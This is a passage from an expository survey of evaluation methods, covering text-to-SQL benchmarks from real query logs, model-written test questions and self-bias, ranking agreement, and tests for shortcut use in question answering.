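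Company logs are harder to obtain. *BenchPress* (2025) explains that businesses have plenty of logged SQL but few matching questions, and that privacy rules prevent them from sharing the logs. Many benchmarks built from logs therefore pair real queries with invented questions. *Beyond the Harness* (2026), for example, describes a company benchmark of 5,176 production queries for which a language model wrote all the questions.

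Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) built *EntSQL* from questions that people at a company had actually asked. They kept the complex ones, disguised sensitive details and translated the Chinese into English. Experts wrote the correct SQL and a document explaining the company's rules, such as how it defines a measure of profit. The English questions average about 44 tokens, several times the length of the students' questions, perhaps because they were chosen for their complexity. The best system, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, answered 6.8% correctly without the document and 15.9% with it.

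Newer models score high on conventional benchmarks. In a November 2026 test by Sarı, in *AIM-Text-to-SQL Benchmark*, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 got 87.8% of the scored questions right on a subset of BIRD. The scored questions exclude those for which the model chose the wrong database or the reference query was faulty.

The following table compares results from logs with conventional scores from around the same time. Only the SEDE row uses the same model and measure for both.

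| Benchmark | Who worded the questions | Tables | Score | Conventional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEDE | Users naming their own queries | 29 | 51.0 (T5-Large, partial-match F1) | 86.3 on Spider |
| FootballDB | Users of a live system | 13 to 16 | 41% (GPT-3.5 and a T5 model) | 91.2% on Spider (leading system) |
| EntSQL | People at a company | 35 in 15 groups | 15.9% (Claude Code) | 80% on BIRD (leading system) |
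| BEAVER | People looking at logged SQL | About 100 per database | 10.8% (agents using GPT-5.2) | About 82% on BIRD (GPT-4o) |

### Hard questions or hard databases?

The way people ask does not fully explain these gaps. BEAVER has the lowest score in the table, even though its questions were worded by people who could see the SQL. Its databases average 101.5 tables, compared with 6.8 in BIRD, and its queries are more than eight times as long. One question mentions the "Stata building", and to answer it a system must look up the building's code, 32, in another table.

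When Chen and colleagues gave the GPT-5.2 agents the right tables, columns, building codes and similar hints, accuracy on BEAVER rose from 10.8% to 30.1%. Finding this information is therefore a large part of the difficulty, but the agents still got most answers wrong when they had all of it.

LOCuST isolates the effect of searching many tables. Having to find the right tables lowered the F1 scores of the four models Lageweg and colleagues tested by 15 to 23 points, depending on the model and language. This loss is unrelated to how real users express themselves, because LOCuST's questions started from random queries.

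The databases in FootballDB and SEDE, by contrast, are fairly small. In one respect SEDE should have been easier than Spider, because its model had trained on the same database it was tested on, whereas Spider tests models on unfamiliar ones. However, SEDE's SQL is more varied, and its scoring compares the text of the queries. A sensible query loses marks if it omits a condition the user wanted but didn't mention in the title, such as including only open questions. The 35-point gap therefore combines the effects of vague wording, harder SQL and strict scoring.

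Fürst and colleagues also tested whether a simpler database design would help by putting the same questions to three versions of the football database. GPT-3.5's best accuracy on each version ranged from 37.5% to 41%. With 100 test questions, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so these results can't show which design is best. They do suggest that none of the three would have brought GPT-3.5 close to the scores on Spider.

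EntSQL provides the clearest separation, because Liao and colleagues also tested human experts on 212 of the questions:

| | Question and schema | With the long document | With only the relevant rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 33.5% | 46.2% | 84.0% |
| Claude Code | 6.1% | 14.6% | 20.3% |

Experts given only the question and schema got two thirds of their answers wrong, so most of these questions can't be answered reliably from their wording alone. Adding the relevant rules raised the experts' accuracy by 50 points but Claude Code's by only 14. Missing information was therefore only part of the problem for Claude Code. Most of the remaining difficulty was in turning known rules into long queries.

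A question much shorter than its SQL doesn't necessarily have realistic wording either, because a complicated database can make a query long even when the question spells everything out. *Tursio Database Search* (Jain, 2026), an evaluation of a commercial product, reports that the SQL in BIRD is typically about as long as the question, while in the product's own logs it can be 30 times as long. But the ratio of SQL length to question length reaches 55 in part of BEAVER, whose questions were derived from the SQL.

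### Can anyone grade real questions?

One argument for artificial questions is that they have clear answers. A user who asks for "the top 1% active users", an example from Hazoom and colleagues, hasn't specified how to measure activity or which columns to return. Comparing a system's output with one reference query then partly tests whether the system interpreted the request the same way as the person who wrote the query.

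Builders who start from real questions often remove the ones that are hard to grade. For *EHRSQL*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2023) polled 222 hospital staff about what they look for in patient records and received 1,742 questions and requests. They merged duplicates, set aside the ambiguous and unanswerable ones, and turned the rest into templates, adding some variants of their own. Four graduate students still needed five months to write the SQL for the templates, and had to make many assumptions about which column a question referred to. The benchmark reflects what hospital staff want to know, but without most of the ambiguity in their requests.

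People also choose questions they think a system can answer. The hospital staff had seen examples of unsuitable questions, including ambiguous ones, before they wrote their own. SEDE contains only requests that its users could write in SQL. Someone who gets several bad answers from a live system may stop asking that kind of question, so a log from a weak system probably omits some questions that people would ask a strong one. Users don't always know a system's limits, though. World Cup fans asked about players' clubs and coaches so often that Fürst and colleagues added this information to the database.

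These objections are a good reason not to treat a log as a complete record of what people want, but they don't justify leaving ambiguous questions out of benchmarks, because a system in use will receive them. Benchmarks can include them in at least three ways.

A benchmark can let the system ask what the user meant. *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025) tests this with a simulated user. In a sample of 50 failures, over 80% came from not fully resolving an ambiguity, often because the system asked too few questions or none. But asking about everything would be tiresome. The method in *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) runs queries for the different readings and asks only when they give different answers. In the mountain table, "the top mountain" could mean the highest or the first climbed, but both are Everest, so there is no need to ask.

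That agreement could disappear if someone corrected the data. For example, the two readings would have different answers if K2's first ascent turned out to have been in 1952. AskWise therefore also considers possible corrections to the records. When Liang and colleagues swapped values in AmbiQT's databases, the different readings gave different answers in 424 of 1,206 cases.

An agent can also treat disagreement between its own queries as a warning. One method in *Beyond Correctness* (2026) has an agent write two queries independently and alerts it if they diverge, so that it can ask the user before submitting an answer.

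All of these methods need a user who can explain what they want. Dörschner and colleagues observed informally, in another part of their study, that people generally couldn't fix their own ambiguous questions. They suggest offering users a choice of meanings or a proposed rewording. A simulated user with a precise answer ready may therefore make the task easier than a real person would.

A benchmark can also accept several answers. This works well for the five top paid departments, where it can accept rankings by total pay and by average pay. For the publications of 2025, it could accept any sensible set of columns, which would avoid the problem that LOCuST's scoring gives zero to answers with the right figures but different columns. Accepting several answers works badly for "old employees", because there are too many reasonable cut-off dates to list.

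Finally, a benchmark can give credit for declining. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *c* points. If the system has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), so it should answer only when

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If the penalty for a wrong answer, *c*, is 1, the system should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. If *c* is 10, which might suit a hospital, it should answer only when it is more than 91% sure. Under ordinary accuracy, *c* is 0, so guessing is worthwhile even when the database doesn't contain the answer.

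This scoring needs convincing unanswerable questions. *SCARE* (2025), a benchmark for patient records, includes small talk, requests for missing columns and tasks beyond SQL, such as grouping patients by similar medication patterns. EHRSQL took its unanswerable questions from the hospital poll, but the *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (2024) reports that simple filters could catch most of them, partly by looking at short word sequences. Hospital staff had written these questions by mistake, after being told what not to ask, and the questions varied little. The organisers therefore added questions written deliberately to trick a system. This made the test harder but its unanswerable questions less representative of what hospital staff ask.

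## Can a language model write the questions?

Questions from real users are scarce, and experts can take months to add the answers. Many benchmark builders therefore have a language model write the questions. In LOCuST, a random SQL query determined the content of each question, and the model only worded it. A model can also write both the question and the answer directly from a passage or a table. This is much cheaper than paying people, but the test may be too easy or may favour the model that wrote it.

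### Are model-written questions easier?

*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) compares how the same systems perform on two reading datasets, DROP and CondaQA, and on model-written versions of them. DROP questions require operations such as counting, comparing or subtracting numbers from a Wikipedia passage. CondaQA questions ask what follows from a negated statement. For example, one CondaQA passage says that adult manatees lack premolars, and a person wrote a question asking whether an unknown skull with premolars could come from an adult manatee.

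Gill and colleagues gave passages from both datasets to GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model when they began. They first tried the instructions the datasets' builders had written for crowd workers. These worked badly, especially for CondaQA, where at most a quarter of a small sample was valid. The researchers then wrote new prompts, asked for eight questions per passage and used the model again to filter out unsuitable ones.

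A question is "valid" here if it follows the dataset's guidelines, which is a narrower idea than construct validity. CondaQA questions had to be about an implication of the negated statement, and DROP questions had to require some reasoning about quantities, so that a system couldn't just copy the answer from the passage. One of the researchers judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions from the final prompts to be valid. The comparison with the human-written questions used only valid ones for which at least two of three paid annotators gave the same answer.

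The table shows F1 for DROP and accuracy for CondaQA, both as percentages.

| Model | DROP, human-written | DROP, model-written | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 76.7 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 69.8 | 84.1 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 72.4 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 81.0 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 | 76.3 |

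On DROP, all five models scored 17 to 24 points higher on the model-written questions. Two questions about the same American football report show how this can happen. A person asked how many yards longer the last touchdown was than the first, so a system has to put five touchdowns in order, find two distances and subtract. GPT-4-Turbo asked, "How many touchdowns did Kevin Smith score in total during this game?" A system could count his touchdowns, but it could also take the answer directly from the report, which calls the final touchdown "his second of the game".

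Much of the gap on DROP probably comes from the sample, though. Other researchers had earlier picked the human-written questions for editing, and these were unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on them but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the whole DROP test set, which is close to its 84.8 on the model-written questions. DROP's original writers also had to write questions that an older AI system couldn't answer, a requirement that GPT-4-Turbo didn't have.

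CondaQA allows a cleaner comparison, because o3-mini and Llama 3.3 scored about the same on its sample as on the full development set. Four of the five models scored 3 to 14 points higher on the model-written questions. Llama 3.3's accuracy hardly changed, but on a stricter measure its score fell from 51.2% to 36.4% with the model-written version. That measure gives credit only if a system answers a question correctly for the original passage and for three edited versions of it.

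People either didn't notice that the model-written questions were easier or didn't mark them down for it. Gill and colleagues asked 16 language researchers and doctoral students to imagine building the dataset and to choose the item in each pair that better met its guidelines. For CondaQA questions, they preferred the model's in 35.5% of pairs and the person's in 32.3%, with ties in the rest. For DROP questions, the figures were 25.0% and 18.8%. Each comparison involved only about 31 pairs, so the model's lead was one pair for CondaQA and two for DROP.

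A fair conclusion is that the researchers liked the model's questions and the human-written ones about equally. The model's lead looks much larger, at 53.3% to 20.0% for CondaQA questions, when only pairs whose model question was judged valid by both the annotator and one of the researchers are counted, but this removes the model's faulty questions and leaves the faulty human ones in. Gill and colleagues think the model's questions did well because they were simpler and kept more strictly to the rules, while the original crowd workers interpreted the rules more freely. The human-written CondaQA questions also averaged 27 words, compared with 18 for the model's.

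Asking a model for hard questions isn't enough to get them. Gill and colleagues suspect that the step-by-step prompts and filters they needed for validity may have made the questions easier. To tune the prompts for difficulty, they would have had to repeatedly generate a batch of questions, check its validity, pay people for reliable answers and test the models, which would use up much of the saving from having a model write the questions.

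### Stronger generators

GPT-4-Turbo is now an old model, and newer ones can write questions that are hard for at least some systems. In *CHIMERA*, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write 9,225 mathematics and science problems for training models. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small model, got 37.5% of them right, compared with 76% to 88% on four older sets of training problems. Some of that difficulty may come from errors in the answer key, since a correct solution counts as a failure if the key is wrong. GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, checked the answers, but no person did.

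In *SPM-Bench*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to write 2,703 multiple-choice questions about microscope images from recent scientific papers. Gemini 3 Flash itself chose exactly the right options for only 52.6% of these questions, while Qwen3.5-Plus did so for 83.2%. A model can evidently write questions that it often gets wrong. It probably helped that Gemini 3 Flash had expert text from the papers when writing them.

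Unlike Gill and colleagues' study, these two did not compare the difficulty of their questions with that of human-written questions on the same material. So they don't show whether a current model would write harder questions than people would from the same passage.

### Does a generated test put systems in the right order?

An easy test can still be useful for choosing between systems if it ranks them correctly. One way to check this is with a rank correlation called Kendall's τ (tau), which compares the order of every pair of systems on two tests:

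τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Five systems make ten pairs. In Gill and colleagues' results for DROP, all ten pairs rank in the same order on the human-written and model-written versions, so τ is 1. For CondaQA, four pairs rank in the same order and six in the opposite order, so τ is (4 − 6) / 10, or −0.2. GPT-4o came last on the human-written questions and first on the model-written ones.

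The CondaQA result is weaker evidence than it looks. With about 60 questions, each score has a margin of error of around 10 points either way, and most of the models' scores were closer together than that. When Gill and colleagues put each passage and question in a separate chat, instead of giving a model the related passages in one conversation, GPT-4o moved from last to second on the human-written questions. If changing the chat format can change the ranking that much, some of the disagreement between the two versions is probably noise too.

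van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, studied ranking more directly. They tested systems that search a collection of documents and pass what they find to a language model, which writes the answer. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The researchers wanted to know whether a company without labelled questions could use generated ones to choose its settings.

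The study used four datasets, each with 94 to 100 questions written by people. One was SQuAD, and another was ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with long answers. The other two came from the software company Pegasystems and contained real questions that people had asked internal assistants about a product called Launchpad and about sales. For each dataset, GPT-4o read a sample of the documents and wrote 100 questions with answers.

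In the first experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote all the answers and only the search settings varied. The system gave the model one, five or ten pieces of text, or ten with no minimum standard of relevance. These four settings ranked similarly on the generated and human questions. Average τ across the datasets was 0.84 when the researchers scored answers with BLEU, a measure of shared wording, and 0.67 with two other measures of similarity to the reference answer. Four settings make six pairs, so a τ of 0.67 means one pair is in a different order on the two sets of questions.

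The second experiment kept the search settings fixed and varied the answering model among GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model (missing for the sales questions). This time the rankings often disagreed, and τ was negative for some datasets and measures.

Van Elburg and colleagues did not test for statistical significance because they had so few systems. Two random orderings of four systems agree perfectly one time in 24, so high agreement on one dataset is weak evidence, although consistent agreement over four datasets is more convincing. The search settings were also fairly easy to rank, because passing on more text generally led to better answers on both kinds of question. A test that detects this trend might still fail to separate two settings that perform almost equally well.

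The generated questions also made searching look easier than it was. The first passage returned was usually enough to answer them, while the human questions often needed more. On a measure of how well the search ordered its results, average τ was only 0.08. This fits the earlier findings about writers who can see the evidence. GPT-4o was given the document and generated specific questions, such as which award the actor Ethan Peck won at a particular film festival in 2009. One human question from the same dataset was how many state parks there are in Virginia, and the answer depends on the year.

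The poor agreement about answering models has several possible causes. GPT-4o wrote the reference answers for the generated questions and was also one of the models tested, so measures that compare wording may have favoured it. In the human benchmarks for both Pegasystems datasets, experts produced the reference answers by editing the internal assistants' answers, so these references may favour whichever model those assistants used. When the human and generated tests disagree about these datasets, the human one isn't necessarily right.

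### Measuring self-bias

Self-bias is the advantage a model has on a benchmark that it generated itself. A high score on its own questions isn't enough to prove self-bias, because the questions may be easy for everyone. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore divide a model's score by the average score of a group of reference models:

relative score = model's score / average score of the reference models

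They then compare two benchmarks:

self-bias = relative score on the model's own benchmark − relative score on a human-written benchmark

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Model's own benchmark | Human-written benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score | 84% | 66% |
| Average of the reference models | 70% | 60% |
| Relative score | 1.20 | 1.10 |

The self-bias is 1.20 − 1.10 = 0.10. The model scored 18 points higher on its own benchmark, and self-bias accounts for 7 of those points. It would have gained the other 11, for a score of 77%, even if its relative score had stayed at 1.10.

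Yuan and colleagues had seven models each write a benchmark, then tested all seven on every benchmark. For comparison, they used two human-written benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics problems) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects). Average self-bias was 0.103 for mathematics and 0.058 for language understanding, the task they compared with MMLU-Pro. If the reference models average 60%, these figures correspond to about 6 and 3.5 percentage points, enough to change the order of closely matched models.

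If a model saw the human-written benchmark during training, its relative score there will be too high and its self-bias will look too small. Yuan and colleagues found signs of such exposure for two of the seven models on MATH and for four on MMLU-Pro. This evidence is indirect, because the method looks for models that do better on the human-written benchmark than their results on generated questions predict.

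They also tried to find out where self-bias comes from, by changing one part of a benchmark at a time:

| Possible source | What they tested the model on | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Human questions with the model's answers as the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Topic | The model's questions, reworded and answered by o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style | Human questions reworded by the model, with the human key | 0.021 | 0.006 |

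Wrong labels were the largest source of self-bias, at 67% of the three sources' combined effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The three effects add up to more than the total self-bias, so they must overlap or interact, and the percentages are only a rough guide.

The topic figures are the least certain. Measuring them properly would have required people to reword and answer the models' questions. That was impractical for so many combinations, so OpenAI's o3-mini did this instead. Any mistakes it made, or habits it shared with the models being studied, will have affected the result.

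The effect of wrong labels is easy to see with a small calculation. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, and model A picks the first 80% of the time while model B picks it 40% of the time. If A writes the key and later takes the test, its answer matches the key with probability

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

If B writes the key, the probability that A matches it is

0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44

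This calculation doesn't depend on which answer is correct. Model A does better on its own key because it tends to give the same answers again.

Yuan and colleagues prove that this holds on average for any group of models. Let *p*ᵢ(*y*) be the probability that model *i* gives the answer *y*, and let *T* be the number of models. The average chance of matching one's own key, minus the average over all pairings of a test-taker with a key-writer, is

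(1 / 2*T*²) Σ (*p*ᵢ(*y*) − *p*ⱼ(*y*))²

where the sum runs over all pairs of models *i* and *j* and all answers *y*. Squares can't be negative, so models on average do at least as well on their own keys. The advantage disappears only if all the models choose each answer with the same probability.

This suggests that a reliable answer key would remove most self-bias even if a model still wrote the questions. For example, when the answer comes from a database query, the model has less opportunity to add its own mistakes to the key, although the query can still be wrong.

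### Pooling several generators

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Silencer, uses several models to correct one another. The models share topic lists, reword one another's questions and see one another's answers before finalizing an answer key. Silencer then combines their benchmarks into one, giving more weight to those whose scores agree best with the combined result.

Across three tasks and two ways of generating questions, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The Pearson correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. It measures how closely the scores themselves follow a straight line, so it isn't directly comparable with τ.

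Combining the benchmarks seems to matter more than correcting individual questions. For mathematics, with the better of the two generating methods, the correlation started at 0.786. Sharing topics, rewording and checking answers raised it to 0.837, and combining the benchmarks with equal weights raised it to 0.922. The special weighting added only a little, bringing it to 0.939.

Much of the fall in self-bias is dilution. If three models contribute equally, each wrote only a third of the questions it answers. In mathematics, a self-bias of 0.100 remained after the corrections to individual questions. Dilution should reduce that to about 0.033 with three generators, and the measured value was 0.031. With seven generators, it was 0.008.

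Pooling can't remove a fault that all the models share. If every model avoids vague questions, or makes the same mistake about a topic, the combined benchmark will have the same flaw. In commonsense reasoning, the full procedure almost eliminated self-bias, but the correlation with the human-written benchmark was still only about 0.8.

### When the model also marks the answers

The problem can be worse when a model both writes a test and marks it. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied this with translation, which has no single correct answer to mark against. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages that AI systems handle less well: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and each model scored the translations of the texts it had written.

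The table gives each model's average rank, where 1 is best.

| Who wrote and marked the test | Gemini's rank | GPT's rank | Claude's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.222 | 1.525 | 1.564 |
| GPT | 1.509 | 1.222 | 1.782 |
| Claude | 1.457 | 1.506 | 1.123 |

Each model came first on its own test, so anyone who used one of these tests to choose a translator would have chosen the model that wrote it.

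Xu and colleagues define self-bias as the rank a model gives itself minus the average rank the other two give it, so a negative number means the model favours itself. For Claude this is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782) / 2, or −0.55. This definition needs no human benchmark, which is useful for a language like Bemba, but it assumes the other models' rankings are correct. Its values aren't comparable with those from Yuan and colleagues' formula, which has a different scale and the opposite sign.

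Xu and colleagues separated the effect of writing the test from that of marking it by having an independent program score the translations instead. Self-bias shrank from −0.26 to −0.12 for Gemini, from −0.29 to −0.24 for GPT and from −0.55 to −0.09 for Claude. Writing the test therefore accounted for most of GPT's advantage but only a small part of Claude's. No model marks the answers in a question-answering benchmark with a fixed key, so the smaller figures are more relevant to such benchmarks.

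The advantage a model gets from writing the texts seems to come partly from repetition. In languages it handles poorly, a model reuses a few familiar patterns, which it can translate better than other models can. In Gemini's case, 22.3% of the texts repeated phrases heavily. Xu and colleagues found that self-bias was smaller for all three models on the most varied quarter of each model's texts than on the least varied quarter.

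They also report that self-bias is near zero for languages the models know well, such as English and Korean. In their test of open-ended questions, this was true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's self-bias was about −0.2 in both languages, much the same as in Bemba. Most table benchmarks are in English or Chinese, so the generator's writing style may matter less there, but these results don't rule out an effect.

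### Cost, freshness and high ratings

However, generating questions costs orders of magnitude less than crowdsourcing them, according to Gill and colleagues, though they still spent $1,744 on 1,242 human answers to find out which questions were unambiguous. They recommend using generated questions for large, cheap sets of basic checks, alongside human-written questions for difficult and unusual cases.

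A builder can also use a language model to generate questions about this month's documents before any model has trained on them. Models may have trained on an old public benchmark, as seems to have happened with MATH, and they can then recall answers instead of working them out. Generation can also help with very specialised subjects, where it may be hard to find enough people who can write the questions.

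Supporters can also cite studies in which other models rate the questions highly. For *CHIMERA*, Zhu and colleagues collected 200 mathematics and physics problems from each of three sources: GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard problems written by people. A judge model saw one problem from each source in random order and ranked the three on clarity, well-posedness and depth of reasoning. First place earned 3 points and last place 1.

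| Judge | GPT-5's problems | Gemini 3 Pro's problems | Human-written problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.53 | 2.18 | 1.30 |

An average of 1.14 means that o4-mini put the human-written problem last at least 86% of the time. But o4-mini was also one of the two models that had checked GPT-5's problems and decided which to keep, so it was comparing problems it had already approved with problems it had not. Both judges also come from companies whose models wrote the generated problems. Favouring their own company's problems can't be the whole explanation, since Google's judge ranked OpenAI's problems above Google's. The results would fit either a general tendency for models to rank model-written text higher or a real difference in clarity.

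The criteria also favoured the generated problems, because the prompt had told GPT-5 to write self-contained problems with clear, unique answers, which is close to what the judges were scoring. Questions from real users would probably score badly on the same criteria. Nearly half of the students' questions in Dörschner and colleagues' study were ambiguous, so a judge looking for clarity would mark them down, even though they are closer to what a database system has to handle.

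A rating on its own is even harder to interpret. Xiao and colleagues had four models rate 200 of their microscopy questions from 1 to 5, and the average depended on the judge, ranging from 3.86 (GPT-5.5) to 4.71 (Qwen 3.6 Max). They take these ratings as strong evidence of near-expert quality, but no experts rated the questions, and the judges had no expert-written questions for comparison. GPT-5.5 rated the correctness of the answers 4.03 out of 5, yet it got only 54.6% of the questions exactly right when it took the test. Checking an answer can be easier than finding it, but if a model often disagrees with the answer key, its rating is weak evidence that the key is accurate.

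Ratings like these can help find badly worded or incomplete questions, but they are a poor guide to difficulty. Gill and colleagues' human raters liked the easier CondaQA questions at least as much as the harder ones. To learn whether a generated benchmark ranks systems correctly, a builder has to run several systems on both the benchmark and human-written questions about the same material.

### Model drafts and human review in table benchmarks

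In recent table benchmarks, a model often drafts the questions and people check them. *RealHiTBench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses 708 tables from public websites with complicated layouts, such as headings within headings. GPT-4o drafted questions of several types, and annotators reviewed them for relevance, completeness, feasibility and clarity. For the answer key, several models answered each question, an automatic scoring step picked the most promising answer, and a person checked it against the table.

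Wu and colleagues report that six students each spent 480 hours reviewing the 3,752 questions and answers, or about 46 minutes per question. Deriu and colleagues' engineers needed less than two minutes to write a question from a random query. RealHiTBench's tables are much harder to read, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but the work was clearly slow even with a model writing the first draft.

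After the review, some questions also still copied table headings. One begins "How much total time costs Mothers in Both full time", where "Both full time" is the table's heading for households in which both parents work full time.

Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o. It clearly had no decisive advantage, since DeepSeek-R1 beat it by 11 points on fact checking and by 32 on numerical reasoning. But GPT-4o led Gemini 1.5 Pro by only 1 to 3 points on the same tasks, so even a small self-bias could matter in that comparison. If the human reviewers corrected every wrong answer in the key, only the effects of topic and style would remain, and these would amount to less than a point, based on Yuan and colleagues' figures for language understanding. If the reviewers missed some of the models' mistakes, the effect would be larger.

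Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TableEval*, worked harder to get varied questions. They took 617 tables from financial reports, industry research, academic papers and government data, all published in 2024 so that most existing models wouldn't have trained on them. They first gave GPT-4o a template and examples for each type of question, but its questions sometimes stuck too closely to the examples. They then asked it to write as an investor, a market analyst or another specialist as well. The questions became more varied, but few were very complex.

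TableEval kept 2,325 of the 34,161 questions that remained after near-duplicates were removed, or about 7%. Graduate students with backgrounds in finance and statistics removed ambiguous or impractical questions and corrected the models' answers, and two people reviewed each item. The whole annotation process cost about $2.50 per question, so model-written questions can be checked carefully at a modest price.

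The reviewers also removed questions that every model in a group had answered correctly and briefly. This makes the benchmark harder, so a score on the filtered questions understates how often a model would answer the original mix correctly. Suppose two of those models got 80 and 60 out of 100 questions right, and the reviewers removed 30 that every model in the group had answered correctly. The two models would then have 50 and 30 right out of 70, or 71% and 43%. Their order would stay the same, but the gap between them would grow from 20 points to about 29.

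Writing as an investor may well have led GPT-4o to ask about things investors care about, such as whether a company can pay its debts. But the team did not compare the model's questions with any from real investors.

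## How can one tell that a model is using a shortcut?

A score doesn't show how a system reached its answers. Suppose a system receives the mountain table with the question "Which mountain is the highest?" and answers Everest. It may have compared the heights, taken the name in the top row because people often sort tables with the largest value first, or used a fact it learned in training.

Researchers can test whether a model is using a shortcut by changing the item. In a partial-input test, they withhold part of it, such as the table, and the score should fall to what guessing would achieve. In a perturbation test, they change an irrelevant detail, such as the row order, and the answer should stay the same. In a contrast set, they make a small but relevant change, and the answer should change. For example, changing K2's height from 8,611 to 8,911 makes it the highest mountain in the table.

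| How the system answers | Table withheld | Rows reversed | K2's height changed to 8,911 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the heights | No answer | Everest | K2 |
| Takes the top row | No answer | Kangchenjunga | Everest |
| Remembers the fact | Everest | Everest | Everest |

Reordering the table's rows doesn't expose a system that relies on memory, and removing the table doesn't expose one that relies on the top row. Changing K2's height in the table exposes both but doesn't show which shortcut a system is using, so researchers often need more than one test.

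A system that answers correctly without the table didn't need it for that item, but may still use the table when it has one. Contrast sets give stronger evidence, especially if a system gets credit only for answering both versions correctly. In the example above, a system that always says "Everest" gets half of the answers right but no complete pairs. CondaQA's strict measure similarly requires right answers across several versions of a passage.

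### Clues left by instructions and programs

Gururangan and colleagues' study of inference data shows how a partial-input test works. To create the data, crowd workers read a sentence and wrote three more: one that must be true given the first, one that might be true and one that must be false. A simple classifier given only the workers' sentences, without the originals, identified the right category for 67.0% of them in SNLI, the older of the two datasets studied. Always choosing the most common category would have scored 34.3%.

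Some of the clues probably came from the workers' instructions. The example in the SNLI guidelines began with two dogs running through a field. The sentence that must be true mentioned "animals outdoors", and the one that might be true had puppies running "to catch a stick". In the finished dataset, words like "outdoors" and "animal" were signs of a sentence that must be true, and a stated purpose was a sign of one that might be true.

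To see whether full systems also benefited from such clues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test items by whether the simple classifier had got them right. The best of three leading systems scored 93.4% on the items the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it missed. Some of the missed items may be harder, so shortcuts may not explain the whole gap.

Language models leave similar clues when they write the sentences. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI. The models may therefore share writing habits that differ from people's.

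In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) applied partial-input tests to five reading datasets. A program built one of these, the Children's Book Test, by taking 20 sentences from a story and removing a word from the next sentence. Systems then chose the missing word from ten options. For missing verbs, one system scored 52.5% with the story and 55.7% without it, presumably because the unfinished sentence often shows which verb fits. Kaushik and Lipton warn that programs can produce such datasets without anyone spending much time inspecting the questions.

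SQuAD did much better in partial-input tests. A system's F1 score was 79.1% with the question and passage, 14.8% with only the passage and 4.0% with only the question. But SQuAD's questions share so much wording with their passages that keyword search does unusually well on them. Partial-input tests can't detect this artifact, because the shared wording is visible only when the question and passage are both present.

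When questions are meant to require several steps, researchers can check for a shortcut by preventing a system from combining evidence. Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, had a system score each sentence separately. It still found a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of the questions in HotpotQA, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. Finding that sentence is easier than giving the answer, but the result shows that for many questions a system can find it without the earlier steps.

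One HotpotQA question asks for the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. Crowd workers wrote the questions to connect two paragraphs, so a system should first learn that the family is involved in The Oberoi Group, then look up that company. But the question repeats the words "hotel company" and "head office" from the sentence that names Delhi, so a system can find the answer just by matching words.

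Multiple-choice options can reveal even more about the answer. For WikiHop, another dataset of multi-step questions, Chen and Durrett's system chose the right option 59.7% of the time without reading any documents. In one example, the question asks for a person's employer and only one option is an organisation. When Chen and Durrett turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test by adding nine random names to each answer, a system that read no documents scored 68.0%, compared with 70.0% for one that did.

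Whether a shortcut works also depends on how much evidence the system receives. *Multi-hop Question Answering* (2022), a survey, describes a manual analysis in which matching the type of thing asked for was enough to answer 35% of HotpotQA's questions. For example, a system can answer a question that asks for a city this way if it receives only a few paragraphs and they mention only one city. If it had to search all of Wikipedia, the same questions would require several steps.

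### Testing order, content and calculation in tables

*FREB-TQA* (Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues, 2024) tests separately for different weaknesses in table question answering. It uses about 75,000 altered items made from 8,590 questions in four datasets, including WikiTableQuestions and WikiSQL. It leaves out questions about a table's layout, such as one asking for the actor in the first row, because reordering the table would change the answer.

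One test of whether systems rely on the order of a table used questions whose answer is in a single cell. The rows or columns were shuffled, or the row containing the answer was moved to the top, middle or bottom. Almost all the systems did worse on shuffled tables, and shuffling columns generally lowered accuracy more than shuffling rows. Accuracy fell further as the answer moved down the table, and some systems improved when it moved to the top.

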